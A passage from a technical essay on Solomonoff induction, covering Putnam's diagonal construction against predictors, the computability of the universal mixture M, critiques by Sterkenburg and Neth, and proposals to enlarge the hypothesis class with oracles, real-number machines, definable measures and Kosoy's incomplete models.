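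The theorem leaves open whether nature is non-computable, because the mechanism might not be deterministic. *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) proves a related result without assuming a deterministic mechanism, but it requires the experimenters to choose their inputs from incompressible sequences. *Causality* (2016) gives Ω as an example of a suitable source. If the inputs are chosen this way and the boxes can't transmit messages, the outputs of some quantum experiments must be non-computable. For example, if imaginary boxes won every round and Alice's outputs were computable, Bob could calculate them and compare them with his own. Whenever his input was 1, the comparison would reveal Alice's input, so the boxes would be transmitting a message. Non-computability can therefore spread from an experiment's inputs to its outputs, but the experimenters have to supply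 the non-computable inputs.

M can predict Bell experiments however this dispute is resolved. In standard quantum theory the results are random, and their probabilities are computable if the description of the experiment is. Bohmian mechanics is deterministic, but it assumes that the initial conditions are randomly distributed and cannot be known exactly, and it gives the same probabilities. The two theories therefore define the same measure on the recorded inputs and outputs, and M loses at most a constant number of bits compared with either.

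## A sequence constructed to defeat the predictor

The output of a quantum generator or a sealed box doesn't depend on how anyone predicts it. But an adversary who knows the predictor's rule can choose, at every step, the bit to which the rule assigns the lower probability. In 1963, Putnam used this idea to prove that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. The same construction works against M, but the sequence it produces is incomputable.

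### Putnam's construction

Each time the predictor gives its probabilities for the next bit, the adversary picks a bit with a probability of at most 1/2. Such a bit always exists because the two probabilities sum to at most 1. Suppose the predictor uses Laplace's rule and the adversary picks 1 whenever the probabilities are equal. They are equal at the start, so the first bit is 1. Laplace's rule then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the adversary picks 0. After one 1 and one 0, the probabilities are equal again, so the adversary picks 1, and the sequence alternates forever as 101010… Laplace's rule can't detect the alternation because it uses only the counts of 0s and 1s. Its log loss on the first 1,000 bits is about 1,004.7 bits, slightly worse than the 1,000 bits from giving each bit a probability of 1/2.

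A program can act as the adversary against any computable predictor. It may be unable to determine whether a probability is exactly 1/2, so it computes the predictor's probability of a 1 to within 0.01, then picks 1 if the result is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The predictor's probability for the chosen bit is then at most 0.51, so its log loss is at least 0.97 bits for each bit of the sequence. The predictor's own program and a few extra instructions generate the whole sequence, so it is computable.

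M learns this sequence because a program generates it. If the predictor's program has 10,000 bits and the extra instructions take 100, M loses at most about 10,100 bits in total, while the predictor loses at least 970,000 bits on the first million terms. So for every computable predictor, including every computable approximation of M, there is a computable sequence on which the predictor's total loss exceeds M's by an amount that grows without limit.

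Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to use logical principles to define how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam set two conditions for such a definition. First, the probabilities should converge to 1 on any computable pattern that continues to hold. Second, after any past observations, we should be able to compute a number s such that s further 1s in a row would raise the probability of another 1 above 1/2. He proved that no definition meets both conditions. According to Sterkenburg, Carnap accepted the proof and replied that the first condition was less plausible than the second. Solomonoff's theory meets the first condition but not the second.

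Putnam thought scientists escape the problem by relying on the theories people actually propose. They can use the first proposed theory that still fits the data, and if someone proposes the true theory, they will eventually adopt it for good. Sterkenburg, building on a critique by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, objects that this procedure depends on a supply of theories from outside, and that a Bayesian mixture could draw on the same supply. If we count the supply as part of the method, Putnam's proof applies to the method as a whole, so either the supply omits some computable patterns or no program can generate it.

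### How M can be on its own list

No computable measure can dominate all computable measures, because Putnam's construction would produce a computable sequence on which that measure would fail. In Levin's larger class, the lower semicomputable semimeasures, M dominates all the others. To approximate M(x) from below, a program lists these semimeasures, approximates each of them and its weight from below, and adds up the products. No term ever decreases, so the total rises towards M(x). A weighted sum of semimeasures is also a semimeasure if the weights sum to at most 1, so M is one of the hypotheses in its own mixture.

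This is possible because semimeasures can have missing probability. The adversary needs an upper bound showing that a bit has a probability of at most about 1/2. If M were a measure, approximations from below would provide one. The probabilities of all strings of length n would sum to 1, so M(x) could be at most 1 minus the sum of the lower bounds for the other strings. A lower semicomputable measure is therefore always computable. With a semimeasure, the probability not covered by the lower bounds may belong to programs that never print another bit, and no program can compute how much of it does.

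An adversary with a halting oracle can still carry out the construction. For every string x, some program prints x and then nothing more, so M's probabilities for the next bit sum to less than 1, and at least one of them is below 1/2. Whether the approximations of M(x) ever exceed a given fraction is a halting question, so the adversary can use the oracle to calculate M's predictions to any precision and pick a bit whose probability is certainly below 1/2. The resulting sequence z is limit-computable, because the limit-computable sequences are exactly those that a program can produce with a halting oracle.

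M gives the first n bits of z a probability below 2^(−n), so its loss is more than one bit per step. M's total loss on any computable sequence is finite, so z is not computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses nearly the same sequence to prove that M is not computable.

Computable predictors do no better on z. By dominance, a computable measure μ gives any string at most 2^(K(μ)) times the probability that M gives it, so μ loses at least n − K(μ) bits on the first n bits of z. M itself loses at most n + c bits, where c is the length of the program that copies random bits to the output. Since M loses more than one bit at every step, and the excess over one bit per step totals at most c bits, its probability for the bit that occurs must approach 1/2. M never gives a prefix of z a higher probability than a fair coin does, so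 z is Martin-Löf random for the uniform measure, which means that it passes every effective test for coin flips, as the digits of Ω do.

### Why the predictions are harder to compute than M

M's predictions are ratios, M(x1)/M(x), so better approximations of M can lower them as well as raise them. The obvious method therefore does not approximate the predictions from below. Leike and Hutter proved that no other method does either, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that goes back to Putnam's second condition.

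Suppose a program could approximate M's predictions from below. For any string x, the sequence x111… is computable, so M's probability that the next bit is 1 must eventually exceed 1/2 if the 1s continue. The program can check x, x1, x11 and so on in parallel until it finds a string for which its lower approximation of that probability exceeds 1/2, then append a 0 to that string. Repeating this forever from the empty string produces a computable sequence of the form 1…101…101…. M gives each of these 0s a probability below 1/2, so its loss on each is more than one bit. Because there are infinitely many 0s, M's total loss is infinite, which contradicts the finite bound on its loss for computable sequences.

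Leike and Hutter prove that M's predictions are not lower semicomputable, using the sequence of copied bits. Lattimore and colleagues had shown that M's probability for the copies in this sequence does not converge to 1. If M's predictions were lower semicomputable, a hypothesis in Levin's class could use them for the original bits and assign probability 1 to each copy. M would then have to give the sequence's prefixes at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability this hypothesis gives them. But M's probability divided by the hypothesis's is the product of M's probabilities for the copies, which tends to zero.

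M's predictions are therefore limit-computable but not lower semicomputable, and normalizing M does not change this. Leike and Hutter also consider removing the contribution of all programs that stop printing. For some universal machines, the resulting mixture is not even limit-computable, because calculating it requires knowing which programs print forever.

### Which sequences M loses

A fair coin produces a non-computable sequence with probability 1. M can still predict such a sequence well without containing a program for it, because one of M's hypotheses is the fair coin.

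Let ν be any rival predictor, computable or not. By Ville's inequality, the chance that ν ever beats the coin by more than k bits is at most 2^(−k). M loses at most c bits more than the coin. Hence

probability that ν ever beats M by more than c + k bits ≤ 2^(−k).

If c is 10, the chance that a given rival will ever be more than 30 bits ahead of M is at most about one in a million. On almost every sequence of fair coin flips, the rival's advantage over M has a finite limit.

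We have to choose which predictor to compare with M before seeing the sequence. For any sequence, some predictor predicts it perfectly, so if we allowed every predictor, M would count as failing on every non-computable sequence. It is more useful to compare M with predictors that have a halting oracle. There are countably many of these, and under fair coin flips, each has probability zero of gaining on M without limit, so the probability that at least one does is also zero.

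On h, the sequence of correct answers to the halting problem, the oracle's advantage over M grows without limit, but only logarithmically, so it is negligible per bit. M fails more seriously on sequences where a non-computable rule keeps saving a fixed fraction of a bit per step, such as Ω and z, and there are uncountably many of these. For example, if we put the digits of Ω in the even positions and coin flips in the odd ones, then with probability 1 M loses about one bit at every position, whereas someone who knows Ω loses bits only at the odd ones. This example also shows that the set of sequences on which M fails this way is small only relative to the fair coin, because under the distribution that produced this sequence, M fails with probability 1.

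Topology offers another way to compare the sizes of infinite sets. We write down a countable list of demands, each of which we can meet by adding finitely many bits to any string. A property is topologically typical if, for some such list, every sequence that meets all the demands has the property. For a computable predictor μ and a number k, one demand is that M be more than k bits ahead of μ at some point. We can meet it by repeatedly adding a bit to which μ gives probability at most 1/2, since the resulting sequence is computable and M learns to predict it. Another demand is that the sequence contain k consecutive bits to each of which M gives probability at most 1/2. We can meet it by adding whichever bit M gives the lower probability, k times in a row.

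On a topologically typical sequence, M therefore outperforms every computable predictor by arbitrarily large margins, but it also predicts arbitrarily long stretches no better than a coin flip. These typical sequences have probability zero under every computable measure, so the convergence theorem does not apply to them, but the regret bound does.

### Ryabko's theorem on uncountable classes

Having only countably many hypotheses in its mixture does not in itself make M predict badly on uncountable classes of sources. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (Ryabko, 2009) proves that if some predictor works for every measure in a class, then some mixture over countably many members of the class does too. The theorem holds for two meanings of "works".

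The stronger meaning is prediction in total variation. After the data x, the distance between the true measure μ and the predictor ρ is

v(μ, ρ, x) = the largest difference between μ(A | x) and ρ(A | x) over all events A.

Strictly speaking, this is the least upper bound of the differences. The events include those about the infinite future, such as "all later bits are 0". The predictor works if, for every μ in the class, this distance tends to zero with μ-probability 1.

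No predictor works in this sense for all coins. If a coin has bias θ, its long-run proportion of heads equals θ with probability 1. The events for different biases are mutually exclusive, and there are uncountably many of them, so by the counting argument for prior weights, any predictor gives probability zero to most of them. For those biases, the distance stays at 1 forever.

The weaker meaning concerns only the next bit, and only on average. Let dₙ(μ, ρ) be the expected extra log loss of ρ over n bits, compared with a predictor who knows μ. The predictor works if, for every μ in the class,

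dₙ(μ, ρ)/n → 0.

Laplace's rule meets this condition for all coins, since its extra loss grows only logarithmically. A mixture over the coins with rational biases also meets it. Ryabko gives the larger example of stationary processes, whose probabilities do not depend on when we start observing. We can predict all of them by combining predictors that look back one bit, two bits, three bits and so on.

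The proof for total variation selects the list greedily. If ρ works for μ, every event with positive μ-probability also has positive ρ-probability, so μ has a density relative to ρ. Let T be the set of sequences on which this density is positive. We choose a first member of the class whose set T has nearly the largest possible ρ-probability, then a second whose set adds nearly as much as possible to the first, and so on. The additions sum to at most 1, so they shrink to zero, and no member of the class can add any ρ-probability to the complete list. Every event with positive probability under some member therefore has positive probability under the mixture, which is enough for convergence. The proof for the weaker meaning is longer because most of these densities don't exist in that case.

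Some classes have no predictor in either sense. The class of all measures is one, because Putnam's construction defeats every predictor if the adversary need not be computable. Ryabko also gives a sufficient condition for a predictor in the weaker sense. For each string of length n, we take the highest probability that any member of the class gives it, and add these up over all strings of that length. A predictor exists if this total grows more slowly than exponentially in n. For two flips of a coin with unknown bias, the highest probabilities are 1 for 00 and 11 and 1/4 for 01 and 10, for a total of 2.5. For n flips the total is at most n + 1, which meets the condition, while for the class of all measures it is 2^n, which does not.

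The theorem does not require the members of the list to be computable, so it does not show that M works for every class that has a predictor. For example, suppose a class has only one member, a measure that predicts the digits of Ω with certainty. A countable mixture for this class needs only that measure, but M loses a whole bit on each digit. M does badly because no program computes the measure, and adding hypotheses would help only if one of them came close to it.

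The theorem also assumes that the data come from a member of the class. If the data can come from anywhere, we can ask only that the predictor do nearly as well as the best member. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) describes an uncountable class for which one predictor achieves this, with an extra loss per step that tends to zero, while every Bayesian mixture over the class does badly on some sources. This cannot happen with a countable class, where a mixture's total extra loss relative to each member is at most a constant.

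### Two defences of M

Defenders of M claim that it succeeds in every computable world, which Sterkenburg calls universal reliability, and that it does about as well as every computable method in any world, which he calls universal optimality. He rejects both as grounds for calling M a universal prediction method.

Reliability depends on an assumption about nature, and as Schervish remarks, nature need not share the computability limits of statisticians. Sterkenburg adds that if we care only about success in computable worlds, and don't require the method itself to be computable, we have little reason to choose M, because the plain mixture over all computable measures is just as reliable. The mixture is also a proper measure, with no missing probability, and it assumes only that the source is computable, which is more natural than assuming a source that may stop producing data.

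Defending M as optimal avoids the assumption about nature. Sterkenburg compares this defence to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which conceded that induction might fail but held that it would succeed if any method could. Schervish's remark supports the defence of M, since it suggests that our methods are computable whether or not nature is. But M is not computable, so it is not among the methods it is compared with, and if only computable methods count as possible, M is not a possible method.

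The natural way to include M among the methods is to admit all limit-computable predictors, since M's own predictions are limit-computable. M is not optimal in that class, because one member predicts z without error while M loses more than a bit per step. No other member is optimal either, because the adversary with a halting oracle can defeat each of them in the same way. Sterkenburg points out that the argument repeats with stronger oracles at every higher level of non-computability. No level therefore has a predictor that is optimal among all the predictors of that level.

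He also asks how we would use a limit-computable predictor. Before each bit arrives, we would have to stop improving the approximation and announce a number. If a computable rule determines when we stop, our actual predictions are computable, and Putnam's construction defeats them. Otherwise, we cannot carry out the method.

These criticisms are convincing against the claim that M is a method someone could follow. The regret bound still holds, because M can satisfy an inequality against every computable predictor without being computable itself. That inequality is what matters for judging how much prediction suffers when M gives non-computable hypotheses zero weight. A defender can therefore treat M as an ideal that real methods approximate. Sterkenburg finds this advice nearly empty, because any computable method counts as an approximation of M for some choice of universal machine and limit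 on that machine's computing time.

### Neth's dilemma about approximations

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the appeal to approximations also conflicts with another common defence. Critics object that M depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Defenders reply that the choice matters less and less, because any two versions of M dominate each other and so agree about which events have probability zero. By a theorem Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962, the versions, once normalized, therefore converge to each other with probability 1. Defenders also answer the objection that M is not computable by saying we can use computable approximations, but Neth argues that these need not converge to each other.

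Putnam's construction shows that every computable measure p gives probability zero to some computable sequence D. Another computable measure p′ has its own such sequence D′, to which p may give positive probability. If it does, the convergence theorem does not apply, because p and p′ differ on which events have probability zero. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed that p must then give positive probability to polarization, in which the total variation distance between p and p′ approaches 1 as both are updated on the same data.

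Two simple priors show how this happens. Let p′ be the fair coin, and let p divide its weight equally between the fair coin and the hypothesis that all bits are 0. After ten 0s, p assigns probability 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent, to all later bits being 0. p′ assigns this event probability zero, however many 0s have appeared. Before any data arrive, p assigns probability 1/2 to the whole sequence being 0s.

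Defenders could require all acceptable approximations to agree about which events are possible. For example, two people could both mix over all measures that programs can calculate within a certain time limit, each using their own positive weights, and their predictions would then converge. But both mixtures would give probability zero to some computable sequences, and Neth objects that M was supposed to require no assumption beyond computability.

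This drawback may be acceptable in practice. Such a mixture learns every sequence that some program can generate within the time limit, so an adversary who constructs a sequence it excludes has to compute for longer at each step than the limit allows. The limit is still an assumption about the data, and Solomonoff's theory doesn't determine what it should be.

Another possible reply is that a person can adopt M itself as their prior and use the approximations only to calculate what it implies. Disagreements between approximations would then be errors of calculation rather than differences in belief. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma if it were possible, but he doubts that it is, because any physical reasoner can probably represent and act on only a computable prior.

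## Proposals to enlarge the hypothesis class

M gives zero weight to every hypothesis that no program can express, including the claim that the aliens' box is always right. One response is to add hypotheses. This can worsen prediction only slightly, because a mixture that puts half its weight on M and half on new hypotheses gives every string at least half the probability that M gives it. Its total log loss is therefore at most one bit higher than M's on any data. The main drawback is that larger mixtures tend to be harder to compute. The counting proof also still applies to them, so if each hypothesis is a single measure with its own weight, only countably many can have positive weight.

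### Programs that may revise their output

The machines that define M cannot change a bit after printing it. Jürgen Schmidhuber dropped this restriction in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, parts of which he published in a journal in 2002. His most general machines may change earlier bits, as long as each bit eventually stops changing. Such a machine can print h, the sequence of correct answers to the halting problem, by printing a 0 for each program and changing it to a 1 if that program halts.

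With this freedom, a program may keep changing a bit forever and so never define a sequence. Schmidhuber proves that no program can determine which programs do this, even if it is allowed to revise its answer finitely many times. If we run such a machine on random bits, the probability that its output settles is not even limit-computable.

He therefore also studies machines that may revise their output only by moving it later in dictionary order. Such a machine may change a 0 to a 1 and rewrite everything after it, but it may not change a 1 to a 0 unless it also changes an earlier 0 to a 1. These machines can print h, since the provisional answers only ever gain 1s, and Chaitin's constant, Ω, whose approximations rise.

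If we feed random bits to a universal machine of this kind, the probability that its final output begins with x equals a universal mixture E, up to a constant factor. The hypotheses in E are the cumulatively enumerable measures, those for which a program can approximate from below the total probability of x and all strings of the same length that come after x in dictionary order. The probability of x alone is the difference between two such totals, so it is limit-computable but may not be lower semicomputable.

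E dominates M, and the predictions of both are limit-computable. Yet E assigns positive weight to h and to the digits of Ω. If a 60-bit program prints Ω on such a machine, E loses at most about 60 bits in total over all the digits, while M loses about one bit per digit.

But the dictionary order makes E depend on an arbitrary choice of symbols. Suppose we record the box's answers with 0 for "halts" and 1 for "never halts". The provisional answers now change from 1 to 0, which the machine does not allow. No other program for the machine can print this sequence either. If one did, we could approximate the number r, whose binary digits are the sequence h, from above as well as from below, and so compute it, which is impossible.

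E gives the relabelled sequence probability zero, because no program can approximate that sequence from below in dictionary order, and a program could do so for any sequence that E gave a positive probability. Suppose s is such a sequence. Then some fraction q is greater than the total probability of all sequences after s, but smaller than that total plus the probability of s. A program could list the strings x for which the total probability from x onwards exceeds q. These are the beginnings of s and the strings that come before them, so the program could use them to approximate s from below.

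Swapping 0 and 1 changes M by at most a constant factor, but in E it determines whether evidence can ever confirm that the box is always right. Mixing E with a copy in which 0 and 1 are swapped could fix this example, but other limit-computable sequences would still have no weight. Schmidhuber shows that some sequences have short programs on his most general machines but are incompressible on the one-directional ones, which makes them in a sense more random than Ω.

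### Which mixtures dominate which classes

Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, asked which classes of hypotheses have a universal mixture that is itself computable in some sense. He combined four degrees of computability with measures and semimeasures. This gives seven classes, because every lower semicomputable measure is computable. For each of the 49 pairs, he determined whether some member of one class dominates every member of the other. These are the main cases:

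| Type of mixture | Can dominate all computable measures | Can dominate all lower semicomputable semimeasures | Can dominate all limit-computable measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable semimeasure | No | No | No |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit-computable measure | Yes | Yes | No |

Putnam's construction explains the first row. The mixture M succeeds in the second row, and normalized M succeeds in the third. Hutter proves the entries in the last column by showing that a function is limit-computable exactly when a program with a halting oracle can compute it to any precision.

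If a program produces guesses that converge to a number, we can use the oracle to find that number to within any given tolerance. We ask whether any later guess will differ from the current one by more than the tolerance, which the oracle can answer because a search for such a guess either halts or runs forever. If the answer is yes, we move on to a later guess and ask again. Because the guesses converge, the answer must eventually be no. Conversely, an ordinary program can produce guesses that converge to the result of a program that consults the oracle. It repeats the calculation using provisional answers, based on which programs have halted so far. The original program reads only finitely many of the oracle's answers before it finishes, so eventually all the provisional answers used are right and the result settles.

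Putnam's construction still works if the predictor and the adversary both have the oracle. So no semimeasure computable with the oracle dominates all measures computable with it, and by the equivalence, no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures.

Of the seven classes, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are therefore the largest that a limit-computable mixture can dominate, so Hutter gives M a special role. But he notes that there is no largest class overall. If we give half the weight to a limit-computable mixture and half to a limit-computable sequence that it does not dominate, we get another limit-computable mixture that dominates that sequence as well as everything the first mixture did. Schmidhuber's class is a more natural extension because E, like M, belongs to the class it dominates.

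### The arithmetical hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy measures how far a problem is from being computable. It classifies yes-or-no questions by the pattern of "there is" and "for every" that they require:

- Σ₁ questions ask whether there is a number k that passes a computable check. "Does this program halt?" is an example, with k as the number of steps.
- Π₁ questions ask whether every k passes such a check, as in "Does this program run forever?"
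- Σ₂ questions ask whether there is a k such that every m passes a check that involves both numbers.
- Π₂ questions ask whether for every k there is such an m. "Does this program print infinitely many bits?" is an example, because for every k there must be a number of steps m after which the program has printed k bits.

Higher levels add more alternations of quantifiers. Problems that are both Σₙ and Πₙ form the level Δₙ. A program can solve the problems in Δ₁, and it can solve those in Δ₂ in the limit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes each level in terms of machines that have a halting oracle for the level below.

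To place a mixture in the hierarchy, we ask whether the probability it gives to a string exceeds a given fraction. Leike and Hutter classify four variants of M in this way.

| Variant | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next bits |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ₁ | Δ₂ |
| M, normalized | Δ₂ | Δ₂ |
| M without programs that stop printing | Π₂ | Δ₃ |
| The same, normalized | Δ₃ | Δ₃ |

They prove that none of these problems belongs to a lower level, although for the last two rows they prove it only for particular universal machines. The third variant's value for a string x is the limit, as n grows, of the sum of M's probabilities for all n-bit continuations of x. The sum can only fall as n grows, because some programs stop printing. The statement that the limit is at least q has the Π₂ form, because it means that for every n and every tolerance, some stage of the approximation brings the sum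 above q minus the tolerance.

Leike and Hutter require any ideal model to be at least limit-computable, so that we can interrupt the program at any time and still have a provisional answer. M and E meet this condition.

### Programs with a halting oracle

We can give all programs a halting oracle instead of letting them revise their output. The construction of M then works as before. A program with the oracle can list all the semimeasures that such programs can approximate from below, and a weighted sum of these, M′, dominates them all.

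M′ contains every limit-computable measure, because a program with the oracle can compute them. So M′ gives positive weight to h, whichever symbol stands for "halts", and to the sequence an adversary constructs to defeat M. The probability that the box will never make a mistake is zero under M, but under M′ it is positive and approaches 1 as correct answers accumulate.

It does so slowly, because M′ also contains the mimics, and the best of these need only a little over one extra bit each time the number of answers doubles. The odds favoring a genuine oracle over the mimics therefore grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of answers. The odds favoring "all ravens are black" over Laplace's rule grow at a similar rate as more black ravens are observed.

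M′ is one level higher in the hierarchy than M, with probabilities in Σ₂ and predictions in Δ₃. No ordinary program can approximate M′, even in the limit. If one could, M′ would be a limit-computable semimeasure that dominates all limit-computable measures, and Hutter proved that no such semimeasure exists. So M′ fails Leike and Hutter's condition, while E meets the condition and gives weight to the box, at least under one labelling.

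The enlarged class also has the original problem. Suppose the aliens offer a second box, which answers halting questions about programs that can consult the first. Turing's proof applies to these programs too, so no program with access to only the first box can reproduce the second box's answers. The claim that the second box is always right has zero weight in M′.

We could add an oracle for the second box, then one for a third, and so on. A mixture over all these finite levels gives positive weight to every box in the series. But this mixture is not in any level of the hierarchy, and an adversary who can calculate its predictions can still construct a sequence that defeats it. The whole series of oracles also adds only countably many hypotheses, so for a coin with a typical real-valued bias, there is still no hypothesis with exactly that bias.

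### Machines that compute with exact real numbers

Oracles add specific non-computable information, but a machine that handles real numbers directly seems better suited to continuous laws. A reader commenting on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, objects that Turing machines favour discrete theories, because a theory of continuous fields must also include routines for real arithmetic. The reader suggests measuring simplicity on a hypothetical computer whose memory holds real numbers.

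In 1989, Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale defined a machine in which each memory cell holds a real number with all its digits. In one step, the machine can add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers exactly, or check whether a number is at least zero and choose its next instruction accordingly. Its programs may contain real constants.

All of the machine's extra power to print sequences comes from these constants. A program that starts with only 0 and 1 can produce only fractions, which an ordinary program can also handle. It can't store √2 exactly, because no finite number of arithmetic steps leads from fractions to √2. But with a suitable constant, the machine can print any infinite binary sequence. The program contains the number with those binary digits and applies the doubling map, checking at each step whether the current value is at least 1/2. If the constant is r, the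 program prints the answers to the halting problem.

There are as many programs with real-valued constants as there are real numbers, so most must have zero weight. The natural alternative is to assign weights only to the finite program texts, with blanks for the constants, and to put a probability density over the values that fill them. With a uniform density between 0 and 1, a program that prints the binary digits of its constant produces the same distribution as fair coin flips. A program that simulates a coin with its constant as the bias produces the Laplace mixture, and M already contains both distributions.

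M contains every hypothesis that we get in this way from a uniform density. To approximate the probability that the output begins with a given string, an ordinary program can divide the range of each constant into short intervals. For each combination of intervals, it follows the machine's calculation and uses algebra to recognise quantities that are zero for all values of the constants. It counts a combination if every comparison has the same result throughout it and the output begins with the string. The points where a comparison changes its result have a total volume of zero, so the combined volume of the counted combinations rises towards the correct probability as the intervals shrink. The hypothesis is therefore a lower semicomputable semimeasure.

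With densities, the real-number machine can thus change the weights of hypotheses but adds none to M. The reader's complaint about Turing machines is partly fair, because if the routines for real arithmetic take 2,000 bits, a continuous law starts up to 2,000 bits behind a discrete one. This gap does not grow with the data.

### Hypotheses definable in a formal language

Another proposal gives weight to every measure that a formula can define, whether or not a program can compute it. Shorter definitions get more weight, as shorter programs do. The language of arithmetic, which describes whole numbers using addition, multiplication, "there is" and "for every", is enough to define the answers of every box in the series above.

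In his post, Dai argues that even this would not be enough. He relies on Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. If arithmetic had a formula for "sentence number n is true", we could use it to construct a self-referential sentence that would be true if and only if it were not true.

Suppose aliens offer a device that they claim can tell whether any sentence of the language is true. No formula can define the measure on which the device is always right, because another formula could then use that measure to define truth, contrary to Tarski's theorem. The claim therefore has zero weight, although a person would give it some small credence. A richer language can define that measure, but the same argument applies to a device for the richer language.

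Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, gives a related argument that works directly with probabilities. Let P be any definable distribution over an infinite list of objects. For each n, let xₙ be the first object whose probability under P is below 9^(−n). Another distribution can give each xₙ a probability of at least 3^(−n), because these add up to only 1/2, and distribute the rest in some other way. It gives xₙ more than 3^n times the probability that P does, so P does not dominate it. The new distribution has a short definition in terms of P, though it may be definable only in a richer language. (Dai uses thresholds that shrink far faster.)

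One commenter on the post objected that the device is impossible, so zero is the right weight. If the device could judge all statements about the universe, we could ask it about the sentence "the device will answer no to this sentence", and either answer would be wrong. Dai replied that his device judges only sentences of a fixed language, which need not be able to describe the device. His reply is convincing, since there is no contradiction if the universe requires a richer language than the device understands.

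Another reply was that the problem affects far more than Solomonoff induction. For any collection of formal languages, the truth predicate for all of them together lies outside the collection. Dai agreed, but said he wanted either a prior that gives every such device some weight or a good reason to give some of them zero weight, and he knew of neither.

The proposal also makes the mixture much harder to use. A commenter asks whether the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1" should add to the probability of 0 or of 1. The continuum hypothesis is the statement that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Under the standard interpretation of second-order set theory, it is either true or false, but no accepted system of proof settles which. A program can approximate M's predictions in the limit, but nobody knows how to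 begin approximating the new mixture's predictions. Dai compares this problem to decisions that depend on other unproved statements, and hopes that one theory of mathematical uncertainty could cover both.

In the 2009 discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky defended M by citing its regret bound, which also holds relative to people who reason computably about non-computable things. Abram Demski objected that this argument does not single out M, because other non-computable mixtures dominate M.

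Dai pointed out that the bound covers log loss but not every other score. On the adversary's sequence, someone who always guesses the bit to which M assigns the higher probability is wrong every time, while someone who always guesses 0 is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky replied that M's log loss on this sequence stays close to that of a fair coin, and asked for an example without an adversary.

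Dai offered a sequence of long runs of 1s separated by single 0s. The run lengths come from the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. In each round, a bet on 1 pays 2^(−100) whatever happens, and a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0. After the first few runs, nobody can foresee the 0s, so Dai argues that a person should always bet on 1. But an agent that uses M will bet on 0 whenever M's probability for 0 exceeds 2^(−100). According to Dai, this keeps happening at positions with simple descriptions, for example when the current run is twice as long as the last one. Each of these bets loses the agent 2^(−100), so it falls behind the person who always bets on 1 without limit, though extremely slowly.

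The person in this example can prove that one strategy is better than another without calculating the probabilities. A computable reasoner can therefore benefit from a non-computable prior, even though M's predictions have nearly the same log loss as hers.

### Hypotheses that leave some bits open

The hypotheses considered so far are meant to assign a probability to every bit. The statement "every even bit is 0, and the others can be anything" assigns probabilities only to the even bits. We can represent it as the set of all measures that give probability 1 to a 0 in every even position. This set has a short description, and it covers uncountably many sequences, most of them non-computable. A countable list can include such a set as a single hypothesis, without a separate weight for each member.

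*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) studies convex sets of measures, which it calls incomplete models. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Kosoy proves that for every countable list of incomplete models (subject to a technical condition), there is a forecaster whose forecasts, with probability 1, come arbitrarily close to any set on the list that contains the measure generating the data.

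The forecasts need not converge to the true measure, so an adversary may choose the open bits in response to them. In the example above, the forecaster's probability of a 0 approaches 1 for the next even position and, for any fixed k, for the even position k places later. But this guarantee is weaker than convergence in total variation, because Kosoy's measure of distance gives little weight to the far future. The forecaster may never become confident that all later even bits will be 0.

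The proof treats the forecasts as prices in a betting market. For each incomplete model, some gamblers make bets that would be profitable if the data came from a measure in the set. In the example, a gambler bets on 0 before each even bit. If the forecaster assigns probability p to a 1, a winning bet earns p. Kosoy uses a fixed-point theorem to show that the forecaster can always choose prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit. Each gambler's total profit then has a finite limit. If p were above 0.1 at infinitely many even positions, the profit of the gambler in the example would be infinite, so p must approach zero.

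Normalized M also learns these zeros, by Lattimore and colleagues' theorem on computable patterns in selected bits. Incomplete models can also express constraints on probabilities. In one of Kosoy's examples, each of three possible observations always has a probability of at least 0.1. This model covers any process we observe through a sensor whose reading is uniformly random 30 per cent of the time.

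Constraints like this also strengthen the guarantee for a coin with a non-computable bias. For any two fractions a and b, the statement "the probability of heads is always between a and b" is an incomplete model, and there are countably many such pairs. If the coin has bias θ, its measure belongs to every set whose interval contains θ. The forecasts must approach all of these sets, and the intervals can be arbitrarily narrow, so the predicted probability of heads converges to θ with probability 1. This holds for every real θ, whereas the Laplace mixture argument established it for M only for almost every θ.

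Kosoy proves that the forecaster exists but does not analyse how hard it is to compute. The constraints also do not improve its predictions of data they leave undetermined. If the odd bits in the example are the digits of Ω, the statement about the even bits does not help to predict the odd ones.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, applies sets of measures to decisions. An agent judges an action by its lower expectation, the smallest expected payoff under any measure in the set. A ticket that pays 1 if the next odd bit is 1 has a lower expectation of 0, and so does a ticket that pays 1 if that bit is 0, but the two together are worth 1. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains, the hypotheses contain probabilities and an offset, which is a fixed amount added to the expected payoff. After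 an observation, the offset can account for payoffs in the cases that the observation has ruled out, so that the agent's later choices still fit its original plan.

### Missing probability as ignorance

The semimeasures in M can also represent sets of measures. Suppose a semimeasure predicts a 0 with probability 2/3 and a 1 with probability 1/6, leaving a probability of 1/6 unassigned. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, discuss several ways to interpret this missing probability. It could be the chance that the sequence ends, which some earlier work on agents treats as a chance of death. It could also be a defect of the predictor, which one might remove by normalizing.

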